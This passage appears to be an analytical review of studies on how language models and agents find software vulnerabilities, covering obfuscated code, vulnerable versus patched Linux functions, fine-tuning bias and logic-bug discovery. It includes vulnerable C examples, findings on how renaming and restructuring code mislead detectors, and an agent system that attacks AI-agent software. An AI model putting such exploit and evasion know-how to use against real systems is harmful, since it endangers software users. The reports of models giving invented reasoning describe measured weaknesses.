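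But strange-looking code may simply make a model report vulnerabilities more often, whether or not the code is vulnerable. When the researchers counted any report of a vulnerability as a success, even one of the wrong type, renaming raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on the C files from 39% to 80%. Every file contained a flaw, so false alarms couldn't lower the score. A longer list of suspected flaws is also more likely to include the right one. Repeating the rewrites on safe files would show how much of the improvement came from better detection.

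Some verdicts may also be so close that any change to the code reverses them. Removing spaces and indentation, which don't affect what a Solidity program does, lowered DeepSeek-V3's success rate on Solidity from 83% to 77%. The researchers had set the models to give nearly the same answer each time to the same input, so randomness probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Missing names and false names

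The renaming that misled some models in *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* had little effect on the strongest ones. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that were correct, GPT-5 fell from 0.87 to 0.84, while o3-mini stayed at 0.86. GPT-4o fell from 0.74 to 0.69. It still found 99% of the flaws after renaming, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 59% to 53%. Measuring only the share of flaws found can therefore make a model that flags almost everything look stable.

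A false name can do more harm than a meaningless one because it misdescribes the code. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) planted false names in a JavaScript program that arranges the points of a graph by simulating physical forces. For example, the force that pushes points apart was named `attraction`. Guzmán Lorenzo then obfuscated the program and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn it back into readable code.

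The model kept false names in all eight baseline runs and in all five runs on a second, pathfinding program. But in 15 of the 17 graph-program runs where a false name survived, the model also described the operation correctly. In one of these runs, it wrote the comment "Repulsion force strength" next to the variable `attraction`.

Three prompts told the model to check the names, one of which warned that they might be adversarial. The model kept the false names in all nine runs with these prompts. When Guzmán Lorenzo instead asked for a fresh implementation, the model kept false names in only 20% of runs on the graph program and in none on the second program. It had also corrected false names whenever it saw them in readable code.

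The model may have treated deobfuscation as restoring the original code. The names in the file are the closest thing to what the programmer wrote, so the model might have kept them even when they were wrong. Whatever the cause, a wrong label doesn't prove that the model's analysis was wrong, so a benchmark that grades labels can underrate a model. The experiment covered only two programs and didn't test whether the model could find vulnerabilities. Guzmán Lorenzo was also the only person who scored the descriptions, and knew which names were false.

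### How people cope with the same rewrites

Inferring a lack of understanding from a model's failure on rewritten code assumes that someone who understood code would not fail. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, tested this by comparing small models with 50 computer science students from an earlier experiment. Students and models read short functions and predicted what each would output for a given input. These are the results for the students and the two best models:

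| Version of the function | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 64% | 45% |
| Meaningless names | 39% | 64% | 44% |
| Misleading names | 38% | 52% | 34% |
| Flattened | 34% | 57% | 38% |
| Flattened, with meaningless names | 31% | 56% | 33% |

Flattening code gives any reader more to keep track of. The students did worse on flattened code, but nobody would conclude that they had been matching patterns in the original. A model's score can drop because of the same difficulty, so a drop alone doesn't show whether the model was class matching or reasoning about the program.

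Misleading names lowered the students' scores by about 2 percentage points and the two models' scores by 11 to 12. The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the original ones, at 56% compared with 40%, and none of the models did. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that experts rely on structure. But the most experienced students were only part of a group of 50, so their improvement could be due to chance.

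Another of their results supports the opposite conclusion. Models trained to reason at length tended to fail on the same tasks as the students, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty. For the other models, the correlations were close to zero. The comparison is better evidence about the logic of these tests than about the agents that find zero-days, because none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters and predicting an output is different from finding a flaw.

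### What a stable verdict would show

A model that still finds a flaw after renaming may be matching patterns deeper than names. Training on altered code can also make detection survive such changes. A developer could run thousands of functions with known flaws through public obfuscators and train a model on the results with the same labels. The model might then learn what a missing check looks like in flattened code, as it had in ordinary code. This would be class matching with a larger set of patterns. Li and colleagues recommend training on obfuscated code to make detectors more robust. This may well work, but a model trained this way could pass a test on obfuscated code without reasoning about the program.

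Researchers could reduce this problem by writing a new obfuscator. Rewriting both the vulnerable and patched versions of the code would also prevent a model from passing by always reporting a vulnerability.

### Agents that can use tools

An agent can work out what disguised code does by writing a script to undo the disguise, or by running the program and watching what happens, rather than by reading the code as it stands. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) gave agents a command line, Python and 16 small security exercises, each of which required recovering a secret text called a flag. They tested 13 model configurations on 24 versions of each exercise.

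The agents solved 98.0% of the originals and 97.3% of the renamed versions. Success fell to 64.0% when the researchers added redundant loops, conditions, functions and comments together, and to 28.4% when they used a tool that renames everything, encrypts the text in the program and compresses the code. Almost 98% of all failures happened because an agent reached its limit of 200,000 tokens, the units of text that models process. Repeated wrong answers caused 1.1%, so the rewrites mostly made the work longer. In one failed attempt, the agent used much of its token limit because of a mistake in its own decompression script.

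These exercises were easy, and the agents could solve three of them by running the supplied script. When running a script is enough to solve an exercise, rewriting the code without changing its behaviour cannot make the exercise harder, so success on it does not measure how well a model understands code.

In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on real software. Their system looks for vulnerabilities in programs built around AI agents. One of the system's own agents reads the code and proposes an attack route, and a second tries the attack on the running program. For 20 known vulnerabilities, the researchers renamed functions, classes and variables, removed comments and moved the relevant files. They confirmed that the original exploit still worked on every altered program.

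The figures from Liang and colleagues cover only the first agent, which doesn't run the program. It found the right route in 71.7% of runs on the original code and 68.3% on the altered code. Of 60 pairs of runs, four succeeded only on the original and two only on the altered version, a difference that could easily be chance. Names, comments and file locations therefore mattered little here. It is harder to rule out that the agent remembered the vulnerabilities, because they came from public reports and the altered projects kept recognisable dependencies and interfaces. The study did not include larger structural changes.

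*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that structural changes had a much greater effect. The researchers collected 21 kinds of edit that programmers routinely make, such as moving repeated lines into a shared function, and had a model apply them to software with known vulnerabilities. They checked that each edited program passed its own tests and that the known attack still triggered the flaw. An agent then had to produce an input that crashed the vulnerable version but not the patched one.

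OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's coding agent Codex, succeeded in 63.3% of runs on the original programs. It averaged 36.8% after one kind of edit and 20.0% after three kinds were combined. Across six pairings of model and agent software, the average fell from 32.8% to 20.4%. A few edits improved success rates, including one that raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 16.7% to 26.7%. Most of the rates differ by multiples of 3.3 points, which is consistent with about 30 runs per condition, so small differences mean little.

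The choice of tasks probably exaggerates the drop. Zhu and colleagues used only vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol had already found in the original code. Some originals may have been unusually easy versions of their programs, in which case almost any rewrite would look harder. In a small test, reversing four of the edits also lowered success, which is consistent with this explanation. But selection can't easily explain the whole drop, because success stayed at 65% or slightly above when the code was reformatted or one kind of branch was replaced with another.

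Renaming was far more damaging here than in the other agent experiments, cutting success from 63.3% to 23.3%. The new names could be actively confusing, and an agent working through a large codebase may depend on names to decide which files to open. The effect was largely reversible. When the researchers told the agent which change they had made and let it rewrite the code first, it regained an average of 25.9 points on conventional disguises such as renaming. An agent has to work out what code does to replace a confusing name with a useful one, so it could still understand the disguised program.

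The same help regained only 3.5 points on the programmers' edits, and a larger budget didn't close the gap either. Unlike the agents in the capture-the-flag exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol usually failed by giving a wrong answer. In 80% of the failures the researchers examined, it stopped with an input that triggered nothing.

Missing a flaw after an ordinary edit is harder to excuse than missing one in virtualized code, since programmers make such edits to keep code manageable. Between two versions of Mongoose, a networking library, a developer moved the code that copies and sends data into a separate function. The agent found the flaw in the earlier version, but in the later one it followed false leads until its budget ran out. A class matcher would fail this way if it needed to see the whole pattern in one place, but so would a reasoner that never connected the two pieces of code. Showing the agent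 both pieces side by side would help separate these explanations. If it then found the flaw, the edit had disrupted its search, and if it still missed the flaw, the problem was in its analysis.

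## Whether models can tell vulnerable Linux code from its patched version

A security patch removes the flaw but leaves most of the code unchanged, so a detector that judges code by its resemblance to code it has seen will tend to give the same answer for the vulnerable and patched versions.

Here is an invented function in C, the main language of the Linux kernel, which is the core of the Linux operating system. It stores a label for a device:

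```c
int set_label(struct device *dev, const char *text, size_t len)
{
    memcpy(dev->label, text, len);
    return 0;
}
```

The `memcpy` call copies `len` bytes into `dev->label`, which has room for 32. A user who supplies 40 bytes overwrites the eight that come next in memory. The patch adds a bounds check:

```c
int set_label(struct device *dev, const char *text, size_t len)
{
    if (len > sizeof(dev->label))
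        return -EINVAL;
    memcpy(dev->label, text, len);
    return 0;
}
```

The vulnerable and patched versions both copy a user's label into a fixed-size buffer, as many functions in bug reports do, but only the patched version rejects a label that doesn't fit.

Suppose a detector answers "vulnerable" whatever it sees. On 100 pairs like this one, it would do as well as a coin toss or better on every common measure except the last in this table:

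| Measure | Always "vulnerable" | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable samples flagged | 100% | 50% |
| All answers correct | 50% | 50% |
| F1 score | 67% | 50% |
| Pairs with both halves right | 0% | 25% |

The F1 score combines the share of bugs found (here 1) with the share of alarms that are correct (here 0.5). A detector can therefore score 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, just by flagging everything.

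### Eight models on 417 kernel bugs

*Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) tests models on vulnerable and patched versions of code from 417 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, for a total of 834 samples across 74 CWEs. Two reviewers checked the samples by hand and removed changes unrelated to security. The 628 samples from 2024 or earlier could be in the models' training data. The other 206 are from 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, although Qwen3-4B's cutoff is an estimate.

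The models classified samples one at a time as vulnerable or not vulnerable, without worked examples or tools. In a second round, the prompt also named the CWE to look for. Declining to answer was allowed but counted as an error.

An accuracy of 50% could come from random guessing or from always giving the same answer. To separate these, Zibaeirad and Vieira define a Directional Failure Index (DFI):

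```text
DFI = TP / (TP + FN) − TN / (TN + FP)
```

TP is the number of vulnerable samples that a model flagged, and FN is the number it missed. TN is the number of patched samples that it cleared, and FP is the number it flagged. The index is therefore the model's accuracy on vulnerable code minus its accuracy on patched code, in percentage points. A model that always answers "vulnerable" scores +100, and one that always answers "safe" scores −100.

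The second and third columns of the table below cover the older bugs without hints. The index averages the rounds with and without hints, and overall accuracy also averages the two periods.

| Model | Vulnerable samples flagged | Patched samples cleared | DFI, older bugs | DFI, 2025 bugs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 75.9% | 21.2% | +67.8 | +55.3 | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 84.4% | 16.6% | +43.0 | +27.2 | 50.9% |
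| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 93.6% | −85.5 | −89.3 | 50.6% |
| Llama3.1 8B | 31.2% | 68.2% | −41.4 | −53.4 | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 96.1% | 4.5% | +94.8 | +90.8 | 49.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.2% | 10.5% | +11.9 | −4.4 | 49.0% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 16.2% | 64.7% | −33.1 | −41.7 | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.6% | 36.6% | −26.9 | −14.1 | 11.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 flagged 96.1% of the vulnerable samples and 95.5% of the patched ones, while Llama3.1 flagged 31.2% and 31.8%. The patch barely changed how often either model flagged the code. CodeLlama, whose training data ends around 2022, had the highest overall score, but at 52.1% it is close enough to chance that the ranking means little.

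The one apparent exception was Llama3.1, which flagged 35.9% of the vulnerable samples and 23.3% of the patched ones on the 2025 bugs. But when the hint named the right kind of flaw, which should have made the task easier, it flagged more patched samples than vulnerable ones.

The index measures bias rather than skill, since a perfect detector and a coin toss both score zero. Averaging the two rounds can also hide bias. Mistral was strongly biased in both, flagging most of the older samples without hints and clearing most of them with hints, but these biases nearly cancel, leaving an index of +11.9.

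### Naming the kind of flaw

A model that can't tell whether a flaw is present might still recognise what kind of flaw the code could contain. Zibaeirad and Vieira tested this by giving the models only vulnerable samples and asking them to name the CWE for each.

The CWE catalogue is arranged as a hierarchy, from broad families down to specific weaknesses, so some wrong answers are closer than others. Hierarchical Distance and Direction (HDD) measures this with two numbers. Here *p* is the predicted entry, *g* is the correct one, and *a* is the most specific entry that covers both:

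```text
Distance(p, g)     = steps up from p to a + steps down from a to g
DirectionGap(p, g) = depth(p) − depth(g)
```

A flaw that reads past the end of a buffer is classified as CWE-125. If a model answers CWE-787, which covers writing past the end, the path to the right answer goes up one step to the parent of both, CWE-119, and down one step, so the distance is 2 and the gap is 0. If the model answers CWE-119, the distance is 1 and the gap is −1, because the answer is right but too general.

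On the 2025 bugs, 4.2% of the eight models' predictions were exact and 86.5% were what the researchers call lateral errors, meaning answers at the right level of detail but in the wrong branch of the CWE hierarchy. Most of these errors were not close to the correct answer. Neighbours such as CWE-125 and CWE-787 are two steps apart, while the average distance was 4.95 for Llama3.1 and 6.22 for Qwen3-Coder.

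GPT-4.1-mini did best at naming the exact CWE, with 14.71% of its first answers correct on the 2025 bugs. This conflicts with the paper's abstract, which gives the best result as below 1.3%. Scores were much higher for broad families, where StarCoder2 reached 61.0%. But 60.2% of the 2025 bugs belong to a single family, CWE-664, which covers mistakes in managing a resource over its lifetime, so a model that always gave that answer would have done almost as well.

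The models gave nearly the same answers for the vulnerable and patched versions of the code, which is evidence against program reasoning. But they were also poor at naming the class of flaw, which a model that was good at matching code to known classes should have been able to do. We can therefore infer little from their failures about which method a successful model uses.

### What fine-tuning changed

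Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Zibaeirad and Vieira fine-tuned three models on each of five public collections of labelled code: PrimeVul, LineVul, MegaVul, Devign and VDISC. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The ranges below cover the five versions of each model.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | DFI before, older bugs | DFI after, older bugs |
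|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.9% | 40.2% to 50.4% | −26.9 | −90.9 to −25.2 |
| Llama3.1 8B | 50.6% | 1.3% to 49.7% | −41.4 | −92.4 to +86.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% (7B) | 23.6% to 48.5% (32B) | +94.8 (7B) | −98.6 to −31.5 (32B) |

Qwen3-4B improved mainly because it stopped declining to answer, while Llama3.1 fell to 1.3% after training on Devign because it rarely answered. None of the 15 versions did clearly better than chance. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning changes how readily a model labels code "vulnerable" without improving its understanding of the code, and the accuracy figures support this.

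They also argue that each model's original bias persists through fine-tuning, but their own figures contradict this. Before fine-tuning, Llama3.1 leaned towards "safe". After training on VDISC it flagged nearly everything as vulnerable, and after training on PrimeVul almost nothing, so the training data evidently strongly influenced the direction of the bias. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have reversed its bias as well, but this isn't a proper before-and-after comparison because the untuned model had 7 billion parameters and the fine-tuned one had 32 billion.

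VDISC labels only five CWEs. After training on it, the models' accuracy at naming the exact CWE rose by 27 to 33 percentage points on samples from those five, and stayed flat or fell slightly on all others. This is consistent with the models having learned five classes and no general method. However, only 15 of the older samples belonged to those classes, so the gain amounts to four or five correct answers.

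### Whether the models had seen the bugs

Nearly 60% of the older CVEs also appear in at least one of the fine-tuning collections. Zibaeirad and Vieira found that the fine-tuned models did not consistently do better on those bugs, which suggests that memory did not help. After training on LineVul, for example, Qwen3-4B improved by 33.2 points on CVEs it had seen and by 36.0 on the rest.

Their explanation is that samples with the same CVE number may contain different code. A collection may label every function that a fix changed, while the test uses the function that caused the flaw. They estimate that 84% of 281 overlapping samples could not have helped a model answer from memory.

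The counts behind this estimate don't add up to 84%. The researchers found that 88 samples had the wrong CWE label. They also counted all 49 samples from LineVul as compromised, because its training portion left out the vulnerable function in the eight CVEs they checked. Even if no sample had both problems, the total is 137 of 281, or 49%. A model could also memorize that a function was vulnerable even if its CWE label was wrong.

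The estimate concerns only the fine-tuning data. The split by date is better evidence about what the models learned in their original training. The eight untuned models averaged 44.3% on the older bugs and 44.7% on those from 2025, so they did no better on bugs they might have read about. But models that perform near chance have no advantage to lose on new bugs, so the comparison can't show that recall is unimportant for a model that performs well.

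### Root causes or surface features

A detector that gives almost every function the same label can also get the best score in a study. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* fine-tuned five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on vulnerable functions from real C and C++ projects, combined either with their patched versions or with unrelated safe code.

After training on vulnerable functions and unrelated safe ones, Qwen3-8B rarely distinguished vulnerable code from its patched version. On patched pairs, it found 97% of the flaws but also flagged 94% of the repaired functions. When the safe functions were unrelated to the vulnerable ones, it found 84% of the flaws and flagged only 23% of the safe functions. Its F1 score on the patched pairs was 72.7%, higher than the 66.1% of the version trained on pairs, but a detector that flagged everything would have scored about 73% because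 about 57% of the test samples were vulnerable.

The rise from 84% to 97% is odd, because the researchers drew both sets from the same vulnerable functions. They may have split the two sets into training and test portions separately, so that some functions in the second test had already appeared in training. The model's results would then partly reflect memorization of those functions, and it would have flagged the repaired versions because they looked almost the same. That would still be a failure to detect the fix, but weaker evidence about how the model treats unfamiliar code.

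Training on pairs helped the models slightly more. Qwen3-8B then found 72% of the flaws and flagged 62% of the patched functions as vulnerable, a gap of 10 points. It did better when the fix had changed more of the code, though the correlation was very weak, between −0.03 and −0.07 across the five models. This could mean that it relied on the amount of change, but pairs that differ by only a few characters are also harder for any reader to tell apart.

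The researchers also trained versions that wrote out their reasoning before answering, and these raised fewer false alarms. With reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B trained on unrelated safe code flagged 65% of patched functions, down from 94%. It also found fewer of the flaws, 69% instead of 97%, so most of the change came from flagging fewer functions overall, whether patched or vulnerable. The gap between the two rates grew only from about 3 points to 5.

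The training method may partly explain why reasoning helped so little. The researchers had a stronger model write the example explanations after giving it the correct answer, the CWE and the developer's description of the fix. A model trained on such examples can learn to justify a verdict without learning how to reach it. The labels were also unreliable. The researchers could say only that label accuracy in their three source collections exceeded 50%, and a model that reasoned perfectly would still lose points where the labels were wrong.

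### Grading the reasons

A model might correctly call the first version of `set_label` vulnerable but give the wrong reason, such as that `dev` could be empty.

Researchers had already noticed the problem by 2023, when *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* compared models' explanations with human ones on 228 samples from eight CWEs. The comparison relied mainly on sentence similarity, but an explanation can resemble a human's and still get the decisive step wrong. Because the study tested models of that time, its results are now mostly of historical interest.

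*SV-TrustEval-C* (Li, Branco and colleagues, 2025) changed small synthetic C programs in ways whose effects were known, so it didn't have to grade prose. Some variants put the dangerous code on a path that the program never takes, as if the copy in `set_label` came after `if (0)`. The code still looks dangerous but can't do any harm. Many of the 11 models tested still called it unsafe. This is good evidence that they were matching surface signals, because following the program's steps would have shown that the code was safe.

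The best model on these altered programs, Llama3.1-405B, got 45% right, or 63% after seeing worked examples. But the researchers limited every answer to 50 tokens, which left no room to work through the code, so the test measured quick judgments. They also left out OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, because it was expensive and slow.

Some of the low scores had little to do with how well the models analyzed code. When Li and colleagues asked the models to choose a condition that would fix a flaw, GPT-4-turbo scored 31% without worked examples and 1.5% with them. The larger models often chose "unknown" here. A few examples are unlikely to have removed an ability to reason, so the score must depend heavily on how the models responded to the prompt.

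Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Vulnerability Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, had models explain their reasoning and compared each explanation with the flaw's actual cause. For each of 5,078 real CVEs, they collected the flawed function and its context, including up to three levels of callers, the functions it calls, type definitions and shared variables. GPT-5 compiled the reference explanations from bug reports, patches and developers' discussions, and two of the researchers checked the doubtful ones. GPT-5 also graded the models' explanations, with a reported accuracy of 97%.

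Across ten models, 36.4% of the correct verdicts came with invented or irrelevant reasoning. The rest had acceptable explanations, but the Sendmail experiment showed that a good explanation does not necessarily describe how a model reached its answer.

The same researchers then built DAGVUL, a method that trains a model to write its reasoning as a graph, with arrows from each fact to the conclusions that depend on it. Training rewards correct reasoning as well as a correct verdict. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.47%, almost level with the 76.11% of Anthropic's much more general Claude Sonnet 4.5. So a small model doesn't have to fail at this task. But this one was trained specifically for it, and may have partly learned what kind of explanation GPT-5 accepts.

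### The case against generalising from these tests

Defenders of the newer models can argue that a yes-or-no question about a fragment of code is a poor test of a system that can search a whole project. The fragment may leave out code that changes the right answer. If every function that calls `set_label` already limits the text to 32 bytes, the unpatched version can't overflow, and "safe" is a reasonable answer.

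In CVE-2024-41010, for example, the kernel used a true-or-false field to record whether some networking data was in use. Such a field can't count several users at once, so the kernel could release memory that something still needed. The fix replaced the field with a counter. The function that sets the field looks correct unless the reader also sees the field's type, which is declared in another file.

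Zibaeirad and Vieira anticipated part of this objection by including related functions and type definitions where a flaw depended on them. On the older bugs, the untuned models averaged 46.2% on samples that spanned several functions or files and 44.0% on single functions, so the harder samples didn't lower the average. Context may still matter, because a model that gives nearly every sample the same answer can't use it.

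Missing context also can't fully explain why models flagged vulnerable and patched code at nearly the same rate. A careful reader who couldn't see the callers would still consider an unchecked memory copy riskier than a checked one, and over hundreds of pairs would flag the patched versions less often.

However, the yes-or-no format may have hidden some ability. If a model put the risk at 62% for the vulnerable version and 58% for the patched one, it would answer "vulnerable" both times, even though it had ranked them correctly. Melo and colleagues' measurements inside smaller models suggest this can happen, because the models' internal activity consistently separated the two versions in most pairs. Recording a model's confidence in each answer would show whether it rated the patched version as less risky.

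Tools change the task more than extra context does, because an agent can run the code on an input instead of judging it by reading. Zhu and colleagues' experiment was in effect a paired test with tools, since an input counted only if it crashed the vulnerable version and not the patched one. Because crashes determined whether an input worked, GPT-5.6 Sol's successes there don't show how well it would have judged the two versions by reading them.

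The near-chance results come from much weaker systems. Apart from GPT-4.1-mini, whose size OpenAI hasn't published, the models in the two fine-tuning studies had at most 32 billion parameters. Zibaeirad and Vieira limit their conclusions to LoRA training and to prompts without worked examples, and say that tools or agents might do better. Their results are not evidence that Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview would fail to notice a patch.

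*Beyond True or False* found a similar gap between correct verdicts and correct reasons in Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which are closer to the frontier. Lu and colleagues add a comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their figure of 36.4% pools ten models and can't be assigned to any one of them. Researchers could test a current agent directly by giving it whole projects with the flaw either present or repaired, and letting it run the code in only half of the trials. The trials where it can't run the code would show how much of its ability to tell the versions apart comes from reading.

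## Logic bugs tested against what the models remember

The vulnerable and patched versions of a program can also serve as an oracle for flaws that never cause a crash. If an input makes the two versions produce different outputs, it has probably reached the code that the fix changed. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) used such differences to test whether the company's models could find old logic bugs by reading source code. The researchers also asked the models which of the bugs they remembered.

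The best model found 15 of 21 bugs, including five of the nine that no model remembered. Recall is unlikely to explain those five, but class matching still could.

### Why a wrong answer raises no alarm

In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) distinguishes universal properties, which every program should have, from arbitrary properties, which belong to one program. Memory safety is universal, so a toolmaker can write one check for it and run it on any software. An example of an arbitrary property is "every voter can only vote once", which only someone who knows that the program runs an election would think to test. Logic bugs mostly violate arbitrary properties, so there is no general oracle for them.

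Even a purely technical program can return a wrong answer without any sign of failure. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) describes a flaw in a Rust library that searches text for patterns. The pattern `.abb|b` matches either any character followed by "abb" or a "b" alone. In "zabb", the first match should be the whole text, because that match starts earlier, at the "z". An older version of the library returned "b", a well-formed answer, and raised no error.

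Another programmer's fuzzer had missed this bug because it had no oracle, meaning no way to check whether an answer was correct. For an algorithm, matklad recommends using a second implementation as the oracle, one that is slower but simple enough to trust, and having the fuzzer compare the two implementations' answers. matklad wrote a new fuzzer that caught the bug and found another along the way, but concedes that this is a weak argument for fuzzing because matklad already knew about the bug.

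Most of the flaws that models now find may be ones that cause no crash. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, counted 14,090 vulnerabilities that its NOVA system had found in 3,915 open-source projects. Only 8% were of kinds that suit fuzzers, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). The company didn't name the projects, so outsiders can't check the count. Fuzzers have also been clearing memory flaws out of popular projects for years, which would make memory flaws a smaller share of those that remain.

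### Twenty-one bugs and four methods

According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's researchers chose 21 logic bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in SQLite, eight in image-png (a Rust library for PNG images), three in zstd and one in Brotli (both of which compress data).

The researchers gave the model the unpatched source code and withheld the patch. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and the grader applied a test like this one:

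```python
def rediscovered(inputs):
    return any(run(unpatched, x) != run(patched, x) for x in inputs)
```

Runs were scored only after they ended, so the model couldn't try inputs and watch its score. Each method had three runs per bug and was credited with finding the bug if any run succeeded. This makes the scores considerably higher than they would be with a single run. If a model has a 20% chance of finding a bug in one run, it has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of finding it at least once in three.

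In the blind setting, the model had to infer the broken invariant from the code, whereas in the informed setting the researchers stated it. A hypothetical invariant for an image library is that decoding a picture row by row gives the same pixels as decoding it all at once.

The researchers compared four methods, all with Claude Mythos 5. In agentic code review, the model explores the source and looks for mistakes. In an informal correctness proof, it argues in ordinary language that the code obeys a rule, and a step that doesn't hold may expose a bug. Symbolic execution treats inputs as unknowns and calculates which values would lead the program to a particular result. In the fourth, the model assists a fuzzer.

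| Method | Bugs found blind | Bugs found informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading, of which the engine confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Methods that relied on reading the source did far better than those that relied on specialised tools. Even in the informed symbolic-execution trial, the model found its 13 bugs while reading, before the engine contributed anything.

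### Forming a hypothesis and checking it

When given the invariant, Mythos 5 could nearly always find the violation and write an input that demonstrated it. Most of its failures without this hint therefore seem to have come from not suspecting the right rule. The hint helped proofs more than code review, perhaps because a proof needs a stated rule to start from, while a reviewer can notice something odd without one.

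The informed results are the study's best evidence of program reasoning. To write an input that breaks a given rule, a model has to work out how this particular code will handle it. Recall can't account for all the successes, since the 21 bugs found by proof include all nine that no model remembered. Trial and error is not a good explanation either. Knowing the rule makes it possible to check outputs automatically, but the fuzzer found only one bug under the same conditions.

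However, besides supplying a hypothesis, the hint reveals that the program breaks a rule and usually points to the relevant part of the code. SQLite has to obey many rules, and naming the broken one spares the model most of the search. So part of the gap between 11 and 20 may come from the size of the search, and the rest from the difficulty of inferring rules. A better hint would list 100 rules that the program should obey, including one that it breaks. If the model still found nearly every bug, it would have missed bugs in the blind trials because it lacked the rule. If it found few, the original hint would have helped more by showing the model where to look.

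A smaller, less formal test shows a similar pattern. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog "I've done some things", describes nine bugs that the author believes are newer than the training data of every model tested. Several models could identify each bug when the author pointed them at it and told them what to look for. This is partly because the author included a bug only after Claude Opus had identified it with such help. Anthropic's 20 and 21 would be open to the same objection if its researchers had selected bugs this way, but nothing in the published account suggests that they did.

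A language model can also know the right rule but wrongly conclude that the code enforces it. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* gives an example from code that converts images between colour formats. A function called `IsProperColorSpace` compares the colour model of the user's data with the one the program expects, and matching colour models normally have the same number of channels. A language model reading the code accepts this check as sound. But the function also allows a wildcard, `PT_ANY`, and then returns true without comparing the channels, so a crafted file can get past it. Knowing what to look for evidently doesn't guarantee that a language model will follow every branch, even though Mythos 5 did so for nearly all of Anthropic's bugs.

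### Asking the models what they remember

Ten of the 21 bugs became public in 2024 or earlier, so the models' training data could have included descriptions of them, and perhaps of the fixes too. To measure this, Anthropic's researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs, mixed with some they had made up, without showing it any source code.

The invented bugs are a control for false memories. A model asked whether it knows of a certain bug in zstd may say yes because the question suggests that it should. Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to remember three of the real bugs, but it claimed to remember invented ones about as often, so those three claims are not evidence that it remembered the real bugs.

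The result was much clearer for Claude Opus 5 and later models, which recalled 8 to 10 of the 10 bugs disclosed through 2024 and at most 1 of the 11 disclosed afterwards. Guessing would not produce such a sharp drop at a particular date, so the test does seem to detect real memories in these models, although older bugs may also be easier to remember because people have had longer to write about them.

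The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which recalled none of the 21 bugs, are harder to interpret. Some of the bugs had been public since 2016, and the models' training data probably included reports of several. The models may have retained nothing from those reports, but they may also have tended not to claim a memory, or have needed a stronger cue than a question. In Iozzo's Sendmail experiment, Opus 4.6 recognised the bug when it was given the code, whereas this test showed the models no code.

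Questions about invented bugs can detect false claims of recognition, but not false denials. Detecting those would require questions about bugs the model has certainly read about, such as `crackaddr()`. If Opus 4.5 also denied knowing that bug, its denials about the 21 would be weak evidence that it hadn't read about them. It would also help to show the models a short piece of the vulnerable code, with too little context to find the flaw.

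### Memory or easier bugs

The researchers ran blind code review with nine models. These are the results for three of them, split by whether any model had recognised the bug in the memory test:

| Model | All 21 bugs | 12 bugs that at least one model recognised | 9 bugs that no model recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

Mythos 5.2 found 83% of the twelve bugs that at least one model had recognised and 56% of the others. Memory may explain the difference, but Mythos 5.2 may not have remembered all twelve itself, since recognition by any of the models was enough for a bug to be counted.

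The difference is also too small to rule out chance. Suppose that memory made no difference and that the 15 finds fell at random among the 21 bugs. The probability that exactly *k* of them would be among the nine unrecognised bugs is:

```text
P(k) = C(9, k) × C(12, 15 − k) / C(21, 15)
```

C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*. For the observed split, *k* = 5, the probability is 15.3%. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, adds the probabilities of all splits that are no more likely than the observed one. Those splits, *k* = 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9, have a combined probability of 33%. So even if memory had no effect, a split at least this unusual would occur about one time in three. With three times as many bugs and the same success rates, that probability would have been much lower.

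Memory could still have had a large effect, since a sample of 21 could easily miss one. The success rate on the unrecognised bugs is also very uncertain, because finding five of nine is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 86%.

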